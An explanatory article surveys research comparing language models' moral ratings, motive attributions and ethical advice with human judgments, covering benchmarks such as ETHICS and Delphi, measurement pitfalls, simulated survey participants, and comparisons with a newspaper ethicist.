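# How closely language models match human moral and evaluative judgments

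## What it means for a model to match human judgment

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Since about 2020, researchers have asked them the kinds of questions that psychologists, pollsters and examiners ask people, such as whether an act was wrong, how to split a sum fairly, or which of two essays is better, and compared the answers. A model can match people in several ways. Its ratings may rise and fall with theirs, equal theirs, or vary as much as theirs do. People may also prefer its text to text written by a person. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a reported result is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

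### Where a model's verdicts come from

Language models learn to make moral judgments through training; nobody programs a moral theory into them. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and that text is full of judgments from advice columns, court rulings, sermons, book reviews and arguments on internet forums. To continue the sentence "Reading your sister's diary without asking is" the way a person would, a model must have learned something about how people feel about reading someone else's diary. In post-training, human raters or automated graders reward some answers and mark down others, which shapes the model's tone, its caution and its willingness to take sides, and sometimes the judgment itself. When a finished model calls an act wrong, its answer reflects both the people who wrote the training text and whoever designed the feedback, and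 readers can rarely tell from the answer alone which mattered more.

Studies differ in which part of an answer they compare. The verdict is the judgment itself, such as "wrong", "permissible", or "4 out of 7". The justification is the set of reasons given for it. Advice is a whole text for somebody with a problem, and it usually contains a verdict and some reasons along with tact and practical suggestions. People can easily reach the same verdict for different reasons. One person may condemn a lie because it hurt a friend, and another because lying breaks a rule. A model can likewise reach the majority's verdict for a reason that hardly anyone would accept, and scoring only verdicts will not reveal this.

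In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) write that every decision combines prediction, which puts probabilities on what may happen, with judgment, which puts values on the consequences. In their older example, a bank has to approve or refuse a credit card payment. A machine can estimate the chance of fraud, but someone still has to decide how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) assumed that this second step needs human understanding and "is not a prediction problem", because an AI could not work out values that reside in people. That assumption looks weaker if a model given enough human verdicts can forecast the verdict people would give on a new case. Judgment then becomes one more thing to predict, at least where past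 verdicts are a good guide. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), the same economists still argue that full automation requires people to specify the judgment in advance, and that better tools may therefore make it less likely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes this and treats the human advantage as shrinking as technology improves.

Three uses of language models depend on how closely they match human judgment. Some researchers would like to save time and money by using models in place of study participants. People ask chatbots for advice. Organisations can let a model make decisions or grade work in a person's place, for instance by moderating posts or marking essays. A model that replaces participants has to reproduce people's disagreements as well as their averages. A model that grades has to get the actual marks right, because the pass mark is a fixed number.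 The requirements for an adviser are less obvious, because good advice sometimes departs from what most people would say.

### Four measures and one example

Suppose people rate four acts on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very right), and their average ratings are −2, −1, 1 and 2. A model rates the same acts −4, −2, 2 and 4.

The most common measure is the **correlation**, r, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It uses each rating's distance from the average of its own set. Both sets here average zero, so these distances are the ratings themselves. Multiplying the people's rating by the model's for each act and adding the results gives 8 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 20. Squaring the ratings and adding them within each set gives 10 for the people and 40 for the model. Dividing 20 by √(10 × 40), which is also 20, gives r = 1, the highest possible value.

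Although its r is 1, the model never gives the same rating as people. It misses by 2, 1, 1 and 2 points, an average of 1.5, and it puts acts that people find moderately bad at the bottom of the scale. Closeness in actual value, item by item, is called **absolute agreement**. Correlation does not measure it, because doubling every rating leaves r unchanged. A second model that rates the acts −1, −2, 2 and 1 is off by just one point each time, but its r is 0.8 because it reverses the order within the bad pair and within the good pair. The first model would be better for ranking acts from worst to best, but the second would be better for setting fines, where the size of each rating matters. Likewise, the best-known result in this field, a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's, does not rule out a large gap between the ratings themselves.

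Averages also hide disagreement, so some studies look at the **spread of answers**. Suppose 60 percent of people answer yes to a question and 40 percent answer no, while a model asked the same question a hundred times says yes every time. A study that scores majority verdicts would count this as a perfect match, although the model never gives the answer that 40 percent of people chose. Anyone who polled the model instead of people would report a consensus that doesn't exist. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in models whose preferences are almost deterministic on dilemmas where human answers are more graded.

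A number on a scale can't capture advice and other long texts, so researchers often use **people's preference between texts** instead. They show readers a text by a model and a text by a person, ideally without revealing which is which (a blind rating), and ask which is better. Readers who choose the model's text may be rewarding fluent prose or a flattering tone, so their preference doesn't show that they agree with the model's verdict or that its reasoning is sound.

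### How well people agree with one another

To interpret a model's score, readers need to know the human agreement level, which is how often people agree with one another. If people agree on 70 percent of the items in a task, it makes little sense to fault a model for agreeing with them on 70 percent. Most careful studies report the human agreement level.

Comparing a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other can also mislead. On the question with the 60 to 40 split, two people picked at random give the same answer 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The model that always says yes agrees with a randomly picked person 60 percent of the time. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by always giving the majority answer. A model that reproduced the split, saying yes six times in ten, would agree with a randomly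 picked person only 52 percent of the time.

Averaging the ratings of a hundred people smooths out their individual quirks, so a model with fairly bland ratings will often correlate with that average better than a single rater does. A fairer test takes one person out of the pool and compares both that person and the model with the average of the rest.

How well a model matches human judgment also depends on which people it is compared with. The ETHICS benchmark, for example, took its questions and answer key from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When annotators in India answered its questions on everyday morality, they matched the key 93.9 percent of the time. The questions were meant to be uncontroversial, so the disagreements probably reflect both carelessness and real cultural difference, but we can't tell from this figure how much of each.

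### ETHICS and Delphi

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents ETHICS, one of the first large benchmarks for morality, with more than 130,000 examples in five parts. The justice questions are about whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable. The deontology questions cover duties and rules, including whether an excuse gets a person out of a request (for example, someone asked to walk the dog says it had a walk half an hour ago). The virtue questions are about which character trait a scenario shows, and the utilitarianism questions are about which of two experiences is more pleasant. In the commonsense morality questions, a narrator describes an action and the model has to predict whether people would call it clearly wrong.

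ETHICS was designed to contain clear cases. Several online workers relabeled each example, and the dataset excludes examples with low agreement. Its longer stories come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and include only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent agreement. ETHICS therefore tests whether a model knows what nearly everyone in a certain population thinks. A high score is weak evidence of how a model handles dilemmas, because the selection removed them.

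Models from 2020 did poorly even on this. The best of them, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0 percent after extra training on the benchmark's own practice examples, and 47.9 percent on a harder set filtered to reduce misleading surface cues. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples in its prompt, scored 39.3 and 32.3 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for guessing. The scoring was strict, since in three of the five parts a model earned credit only if it got a whole group of related items right. Scores were much higher on commonsense morality, where RoBERTa-large, another model of that generation, reached 90.4 percent, within four points of the Indian annotators. On the harder set it fell to 63.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

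Some of the errors were stranger than the test scores suggest. For the questions on pleasantness, the models learned to rate scenarios, with higher numbers for more pleasant ones. RoBERTa-large gave "My cup is half full" 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. It rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident for the narrator. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether the models were less confident about roughly 1,000 contentious stories, on which Reddit voters had split. Given one contentious and one clear story, a model choosing at random would pick out the contentious one 50 percent of the time. ALBERT-xxlarge was less confident about the contentious story 56 percent of the time, and RoBERTa-large did best with 69 percent. So these models could often predict the majority's verdict, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether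 voters had split.

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI took the same idea to the public with Delphi, a model that gave short verdicts on any situation visitors typed into a website. The site drew more than four million queries. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*) trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million crowdworker judgments that they assembled from earlier datasets, including ETHICS. Delphi's verdicts could change with small changes in context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On Norm Bank examples that it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3.

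Later results give some reason to doubt Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the gap between Delphi and GPT-3 shows language models need explicit moral teaching. The journal version of their paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-3 rose from 60.2 to 82.8 percent when its prompt included worked examples. GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored 79.5 percent without any. Delphi reached 86.9 percent after only 0.1 percent of its training examples. A few examples can show a model what sort of answer the test requires, but they can hardly teach it morality from scratch. The models had probably already learned much of what they needed from ordinary text, and a good part of Delphi's lead may have come from familiarity with the Norm Bank's phrasing.

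The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors got Delphi to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. The site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Jiang and colleagues later tested it more systematically on 8,094 statements that gave 213 groups of people the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Delphi denied the right in 1.3 percent of cases, most often for poor and homeless people and others of low social standing. When the statements said that people *should have* a right rather than *have* it, the errors fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the original errors may therefore have been bleak descriptions of the world, a lesser fault than prejudice, though the researchers still found bias against some groups. Delphi also called it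 normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive. It had trouble with odd queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which a person would settle by weighing the jobs against the deaths.

The most thorough critique is *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022). They argue that a system like Delphi can at best mimic the views of the people who supplied its data, in Delphi's case mostly white Americans, at the time they supplied it. They add that some of the training data isn't about morality. Delphi judged it bad, for example, to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. Their main objection is that Delphi blurs descriptive ethics, which records what people judge right, with prescriptive ethics, which is about what people ought to do. Jiang and colleagues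 presented Delphi as descriptive. Talat, Blix and colleagues reply that answering a stranger's question with "it's wrong" tells the person what to do, whatever the system's makers intended, and that an average of opinions cannot replace the debate through which people revise their morals.

How serious this objection is depends on how the model is used. A model that stands in for survey participants only needs to mimic a population at a given time, so the only question the objection raises is which population. The objection is more serious for a model that advises people or decides for them, because a model that matched people's judgments perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

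### Contamination

ETHICS and the Norm Bank are still used to test models years after their publication, for example in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). A new model's training text may well include the questions, possibly with the answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 evaluation papers, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn of this problem, called contamination, for public ethics benchmarks in general. A contaminated model can score well from memory.

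A model may also have memorised human judgments from sources other than benchmarks. Psychologists publish their vignettes (the short written cases that participants judge), often with the average ratings, and people have written about famous dilemmas for decades. One example is the trolley problem, in which one can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Researchers can write new cases, or use cases that appeared after the model's training text ends. They can also reword old cases and see whether the score drops, but a drop doesn't prove memorisation, because a model that has memorised nothing may still change its verdict when the wording changes.

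## Rating short moral scenarios as people do

The correlation of 0.95 comes from Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray (2023). In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, they had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rate 464 short descriptions of good and bad behaviour. The bad acts ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming another person. The human ratings came from studies published between 2015 and 2022, including one that developed a set of vignettes based on moral foundations theory and another that tested whether a misdeed seems less bad to people who hear about it repeatedly. The correlation was high for both men and women and across age groups.

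The paper's answer to the question in its title was a partial yes. According to Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, the result suggested that models had strong potential to replace participants in structured, scenario-based tasks. The models could help researchers try out hypotheses, pilot materials and get an early idea of how people will behave. Their known drawbacks included cultural insensitivity, answers that average away differences between people, and invented facts.

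The prompt helped GPT-3.5 by including a few scenarios with their ratings, which showed how people used the scale. The scenarios had also been in print, some for years, so they may have been in the model's training data. Later studies kept the basic set-up but changed the scenarios or what they measured.

### The right direction and the wrong size

Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, led one of the studies that supplied Dillion's human ratings. In 2025 he and six colleagues published a re-test, *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*, in *Scientific Reports*. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they asked two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, to predict how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and compared the predictions with average ratings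 from 940 people. The correlations were again very high, but the predictions clearly differed from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

The two models also gave only nine and 16 different scores across the 60 situations, while the human averages took 57 different values. This comparison is a bit unfair to the models, because averages over many people seldom tie, whereas a single person who sticks to whole numbers will produce many ties. But the models were supposed to predict averages, and Ohio State University reports that they gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. Anyone who used the models to rank those situations would find many of them tied for no good reason.

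The choice of scenarios partly explains how the correlation can be so high when the ratings are off almost everywhere. Schröder and colleagues had Americans rate 30 of Dillion's scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and they print the average for each scenario next to GPT-4o-mini's. The human averages fall into two clusters, with sixteen good acts between 2.4 and 3.4 and fourteen bad acts between −3.5 and −2. A crude rule that gave every good act 3 and every bad act −3 would correlate with these averages at 0.99, the same as GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

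The crude rule comes closer to the human averages than the model does, missing them by about 0.3 points, compared with about 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini. The model's rating is more extreme than people's on 29 of the 30 acts, which fits what Grizzard and colleagues found. This exaggeration accounts for most of the model's error, since shrinking all its ratings by a quarter reduces the average miss to about 0.4. The model's ratings correlate with people's much more weakly within each cluster, at roughly 0.6 among the bad acts and roughly −0.1 among the good ones. These two figures are rough because each cluster is small and narrow, but they suggest that the correlation of 0.99 on this list mostly shows that the model can tell good acts, such as rescuing a kitten, from bad ones, such as shaking a baby. Dillion's full set may have contained more acts in the middle, which would make its correlation of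 0.95 harder to reach than the 0.99 here.

The same table shows that the model's ratings usually vary much less than people's. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average, ranged from 1.0 to 2.4 across the acts for people. Over ten runs of GPT-4o-mini, it stayed below 0.3 for 29 of the 30 original scenarios. The exception was giving a coat to someone in the cold, which had an average of 3.04 and a standard deviation of 2.47. Those numbers fit nine ratings of about 3.8 and one of −4, so the model seems to have once rated the act extremely unethical. Human ratings vary for a different reason, because people disagree about how ethical an act is.

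### Changing a word and the meaning with it

Schröder and colleagues reported these ratings as the baseline for a harder test. They suspected that models do well on Dillion's scenarios because the scenarios resemble text the models have seen, and that models respond more to similar wording than to similar meaning. To check, they changed the meaning of each of the 30 scenarios while keeping most of the words. In one scenario, a person works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, and the new version changes "wrongfully" to "rightfully". In another, changing one letter means that someone cuts off a village elder's beard to shave him rather than to shame him.

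The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States through the survey platform Prolific, kept the 374 who passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each to the original or the new versions of the scenarios. The instructions warned that some behaviours might seem bizarre but were not errors. The researchers gave the same instructions, along with some rated examples, to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b (an open model from Meta) and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. CENTAUR was the most interesting model to test because its makers had said it could simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words.

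The average human rating changed sign in eight of the 30 scenario pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's average never did. In the pair about prisoners, the human average fell from 2.60 to −1.35, but the model's only moved from 3.86 to 3.81. In the pair about an elder's beard, the human average rose from −2.94 to 0.48, and the model's from −3.90 to −3.82. The model rated someone who shut the elevator door on an elderly mosquito (−3.28) nearly as harshly as someone who shut it on an elderly neighbour (−3.47).

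| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

Noise in the human data can't explain the drop. People disagreed more about the odd new versions, but with nearly 190 raters for each version, the averages are accurate to within a few tenths of a point. CENTAUR's extra training on human responses made hardly any difference.

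The results support the paper's title better for some models than for others. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models in general do not simulate human psychology, because they generalize to similar wording rather than similar meaning. This describes the two GPT models well but Llama and CENTAUR less well, since the ratings from those two moved more than half as far as people's. One test checked whether a rater's old and new ratings resembled each other more than people's did. On that test, Llama and CENTAUR did not differ reliably from people after a correction for running many tests. They did differ on another test, which checked whether a single line could describe how both people and the model moved from old ratings to new. Even GPT-4o-mini responded to some of the changes. It rated setting traps for stray cats at −3.96 and setting traps for rats at −1.59, though people rated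 the rat traps as mildly good.

Some of the misses may come from models correcting apparent typos. Chatbots get many messages with typing errors, and a good assistant works out what the user meant. A model that reads "shave" and answers as if it said "shame" may be doing what its training rewarded, despite the instruction to take the text literally. This can't explain the answers about the prisoners, where nobody would suspect a typo. In either case, a psychologist who had relied on the model would have got the wrong answer. The experiment can't settle whether the fault is inherent to language models, because none of the four tested reasons in writing before answering, as many later models do. A model that did might well notice details such as the mosquito.

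### Similar verdicts on a whistleblower, different motives

Grizzard and Schröder compared single ratings of each act. These ratings can't show whether people and a model that give an act the same verdict also attribute it to the same motives.

Early studies suggested that models can reach the same verdicts as people while weighing the factors in a story differently. One project collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers and labelled each with the factors that the original researchers had varied. Newer models agreed with people more closely overall, but they weighted the factors quite differently than people did. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight published experiments with Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1, GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat 70b. The match with people varied between experiments, so a good match in one was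 weak evidence of a good match in another.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, looked directly at motives, using a story and human ratings from an earlier study by Brotzeller and colleagues. In the story, a hospital doctor, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Bauer says nothing, tells the hospital's compliance department, reports it to an outside regulator, or goes to a national newspaper. Readers then rate Bauer's character on 16 traits and answer 12 questions about Bauer's motives, all on a scale from 1 to 6. The questions cover four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and hostility towards a colleague.

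One group of 125 people read the story as something that had just happened in their own team, and another 742 people read a version in which they had heard about it some time afterwards. Wu and Dreher gave both versions to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b. Each prompt told the model to respond as a person from Germany and specified the person's age, gender and whether they were a student. The mix of these traits was close to that of the human sample. The five models gave 200 answers each for every ending and version, 8,000 in all.

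The models did well on character. Most of them rated Bauer higher for speaking up than for keeping quiet, and generally highest for going to the compliance department or the regulator, as people did. With the first-hand story, the correlations between the models' averages and people's were between 0.90 and 0.95. Wu and Dreher warn against reading too much into these correlations, because each is based on just four numbers, one for each ending. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated silence (4.09) and going to the newspaper (4.08) almost the same.

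The results for the motives differed. For the first-hand story, the table shows how much each rating changed between the version in which Bauer keeps quiet and those in which Bauer speaks up.

| Rating | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini-2.5-Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
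| Wish to help | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

People thought a doctor who spoke up acted more from duty and with more hostility than one who kept quiet, but no more from a wish to help. All five models rated the wish to help as stronger when the doctor spoke up, and three rated hostility slightly lower. The models' ratings of Dr Bauer were mostly admiring, while people's were mixed. Gemini's duty rating changed by 4.95 points, almost the most a six-point scale allows.

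The human figure for the wish to help is uncertain by about half a point in either direction because the first-hand group was small. Llama's 0.65 is just outside that range, and the other four models, at 1.74 or more, are well outside it. Unlike the exaggeration in Grizzard's study, this difference would mostly remain if the models' ratings were rescaled to fit people's, because people and models disagree about which motives go with the act.

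Models and people also differ in how much a bad motive affects their ratings. People who thought Bauer wanted to harm a colleague rated Bauer's character somewhat lower. This link was weaker in the models, clearly so in four of the five, though GPT-4o's result was less stable when Wu and Dreher repeated the test on smaller samples. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which alone can make a link look weaker than it is. For two of the endings, Gemini's duty ratings did not vary across its simulated respondents.

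The evidence on the two versions of the story is weaker. People who had heard about the events later rated Bauer's behaviour 0.34 points lower on duty, while the models' ratings changed only by between −0.06 and 0.07. It is unclear whether distance from the events lowered people's ratings, because the second sample was also about 16 years older on average, came from a different source and contained far fewer students. Telling the models to be older, or to be students, also changed their ratings little. All of these results come from one story, and Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analyses.

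They leave open why the models rate whistleblowers so favorably. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, since it teaches models to be helpful and considerate, which could make them less likely to attribute a whistleblower's actions to spite. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes supporting evidence from a large study. The training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant made it worse at mimicking people, and the effect grew with each new generation of models. If that also holds for moral ratings, newer models may be worse stand-ins for people even as they improve at nearly everything else.

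### Newer models

*Human realignment*, the closest thing to a rerun on a model from 2026, used different cases. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim put the trolley problem and similar dilemmas to people and to several models, according to the summary quoted in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026). They wanted to know whether models could help decide legal cases in line with the public's moral convictions, and whether explicit instructions would bring the models closer to people.

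In the baseline experiment, the GPT models' decisions were far from people's. GPT-3.5, which had tracked people's judgments well on Dillion's scenarios, often refused to decide. GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian", going by consequences alone, and practically ignored an instruction to decide by duties and prohibitions instead. OpenAI's o3-mini followed that instruction faithfully but did not balance the two approaches when told to. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four models from other companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions were closest to people's. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo leaned strongly towards utilitarian answers, and instructions had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to instructions.

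Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the newest of these models, but it also comes from a different company with its own post-training, so the comparison can't show which difference explains its result. The result also doesn't show how the model would rate the prisoners or Dr Bauer. The study does suggest that the 0.95 applies to a narrower range of cases, because the same GPT-3.5 that could predict what people think of clear-cut acts was of little use when two moral considerations conflicted. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models of late 2026.

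### Models in place of participants

Defenders of simulated participants can accept nearly all of this and still object that researchers often need only an average, or only need to know whether a change in a story makes people more or less approving. There is good evidence that models can help with that. Wu and Dreher cite a *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in which models forecast the average effects of treatments across social science experiments. Even Schröder and colleagues, who tell psychologists not to use models as participants, accept them for brainstorming, improving materials and pilot testing (a small trial run before the main study). Both sides allow piloting, and it is a good test of the claim that averages are enough.

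The easiest task of a pilot study is to check whether readers will see an act as good or bad, and a model can do this for ordinary acts. On Schröder's 30 original scenarios, GPT-4o-mini put every act on the same side of the scale as people did.

Finding two equally bad scenarios, so that an experiment can vary something else, is a more demanding task. The models give many acts the same score, which is a serious problem here. GPT-4o-mini rated breaking a wounded fighter's hand for information (−3.94) about the same as confining one's wife to the house (−3.98), but the people in Schröder's study rated them 0.7 points apart.

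Pilots also show whether a new manipulation works. Researchers would probably most like help with this, since no one has data on a new manipulation yet, but the models in Schröder's study failed at it. A researcher who changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully" and piloted both versions on GPT-4o-mini would have concluded that the change made no difference and perhaps dropped the experiment.

Using a model's ratings to plan a study can also lead researchers to recruit the wrong number of people. A study looking for an effect half as large needs four times as many people. In Wu and Dreher's data, speaking up improved ratings of Dr Bauer's character by 1.23 points among people, 2.27 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the spread of ratings were the same, someone who planned the study from GPT-4o's figure would recruit fewer than a third of the people needed, and someone who used Llama-3.1-8B's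 would recruit about four times as many as needed. The errors go in both directions, so no standard correction would fix them.

All five models got the direction of the effect right for character ratings, but not for motives. A pilot study on any of the five would have predicted that whistleblowers seem more eager to help, but the people in the study did not see them that way. A larger comparison suggests that such errors are common. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with language models. The models reproduced simple effects more reliably than interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, and they often made effects too large. Much psychology research is about interactions, so the models are less reliable on many of the questions researchers care about.

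So the defenders are right about a fairly small set of uses. Models can catch obvious mistakes in familiar material, and they can often predict the direction of a simple effect. But a researcher can't tell from the model's answers alone whether a new study belongs to that set, and asking the model again doesn't help. *Consistently Wrong* (Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a survey about plant-based meat run in three weekly waves, with human samples and with simulated respondents from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing people's. The survey wasn't about morality, but the same problem applies to moral ratings. Two hundred answers from GPT-4o are repeated readings from one system, so their average can be very precise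 and still be wrong.

Schröder and colleagues relay a stronger objection from Harding and colleagues (2024), that if researchers have to check every simulation against human data before they can trust it, they might as well use the human data. This is convincing for a single small study, but less so for a large one, where a modest amount of human data could correct many model ratings. Suppose a team wants the average rating of 2,000 scenarios. A model rates them all, and its average is 0.8. People rate 200 of them, picked at random, and on those the model is 0.3 points too high on average. The corrected average is 0.5, and it requires only a tenth as many human ratings. It is less certain than if people had rated everything, because the 200 might not be typical, but the team can estimate how uncertain it is.

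This only works for the average across the whole set. The model's large errors in one direction can cancel out its errors in the other, as they would for the mosquito and the rightfully convicted prisoners. For any one of the 1,800 scenarios that no person has rated, the team still has only the model's rating.

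## AI advice compared with a newspaper ethicist

People with a moral problem usually want to know what to do and why, which a rating alone doesn't tell them. Several research teams have therefore tested whether readers like a language model's advice at least as much as a person's. They generally do, even when the person is a philosopher with a column in the *New York Times*. Few of the studies measured anything that could show whether the model's advice is also better.

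### The comparative moral Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that a machine counts as intelligent if judges who question it can't tell its replies from a person's. Half a century later, Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a moral version, in which the judges ask only about right and wrong. They noticed that a machine whose answers were better than people's would fail, because it would be easy to spot. They therefore proposed the comparative moral Turing test, in which the judges decide which answers are morally better instead of guessing who wrote them. The machine passes if its answers are at least as good as the person's.

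Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions of the test on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They knew of no earlier systematic attempt at either. They used ten short descriptions of misbehaviour. Five involve harm, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint to pay for drugs, and five only break a convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. In an introductory philosophy course, 68 undergraduates explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and trained raters picked the best answer for each act. GPT-4 had one try per act, and the researchers capped its answers at 600 characters because it otherwise wrote far more than the students.

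The 286 US adults in the final sample compared the two answers for each act without knowing that a machine had written one of them. They said which writer seemed more intelligent, trustworthy, virtuous and so on, or that they had no preference. GPT-4's lead is the number of pairs in which a participant chose GPT-4 minus the number in which they chose the student, and it can range from −10 to 10. The average lead was 2.96 for intelligence, 2.40 for rationality, 2.10 for agreement with the answer, 1.54 for trustworthiness and 1.17 for virtue. The two tied on compassion and did not differ reliably in bias or emotionality.

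GPT-4 passed the comparative test, but by less than the paper's wording suggests. Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, but the statistic behind this mostly reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, and they didn't favour it by much. If nobody had declared a tie, a lead of 1.17 would mean that participants judged GPT-4's answer more virtuous in about 5.6 of the ten pairs and the student's in 4.4.

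First-year philosophy students are also a fairly weak comparison group, even with the best answers picked from 68. Few people need advice about acts like armed robbery, so on the harmful acts at least, participants were probably comparing two justifications for the same verdict. The researchers suggest a harder test, with more complex cases and human answers from people trained in ethics.

After the ratings, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants which one. Until then, only seven people had suspected a machine. Once they knew, they identified GPT-4's answer 71 percent of the time on average, and 80 percent of participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary moral Turing test. The researchers think the higher quality of its answers may have helped participants identify it, as Allen, Varner and Zinser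 had worried could happen. But participants mostly cited word choice and length, each mentioned by about 70 percent.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4 against "The Ethicist"

A published columnist is a more demanding comparison for AI advice. Kwame Anthony Appiah, who teaches philosophy and law at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in "The Ethicist", a weekly column in the *New York Times Magazine*.

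*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with Appiah's. Three of its four authors had also worked on the study that produced the correlation of 0.95. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes a first experiment in which 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants, and slightly preferred the model's. In the second experiment, 900 people rated GPT-4o's and Appiah's advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and about equally nuanced. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the behavioural scientist Maximilian Maier describes GPT-4o's lead as slight. Participants in both experiments could often tell which texts came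 from a machine, so these models also passed the comparative test without passing the ordinary one.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, wanted some judges who knew more about ethics. In the autumn of 2023 they recruited three panels totaling 187 people: 100 from Prolific, 69 Wharton MBA students, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), of whom 17 replied. The panels judged Appiah's and GPT-4's answers to 20 letters from the column without knowing who had written which. Some members rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers to a letter and chose the more useful one.

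The ratings were nearly identical. GPT-4's answers scored 0.11 points higher, and the data are consistent with a true difference anywhere from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's. When people had to choose, they picked GPT-4's answer 57 percent of the time, barely enough to rule out an even split. These choices varied across panels.

| Panel | Chose GPT-4's answer | Range that fits the data (95 percent confidence) |
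|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants | 59.6% | 54–68% |
| Experts | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
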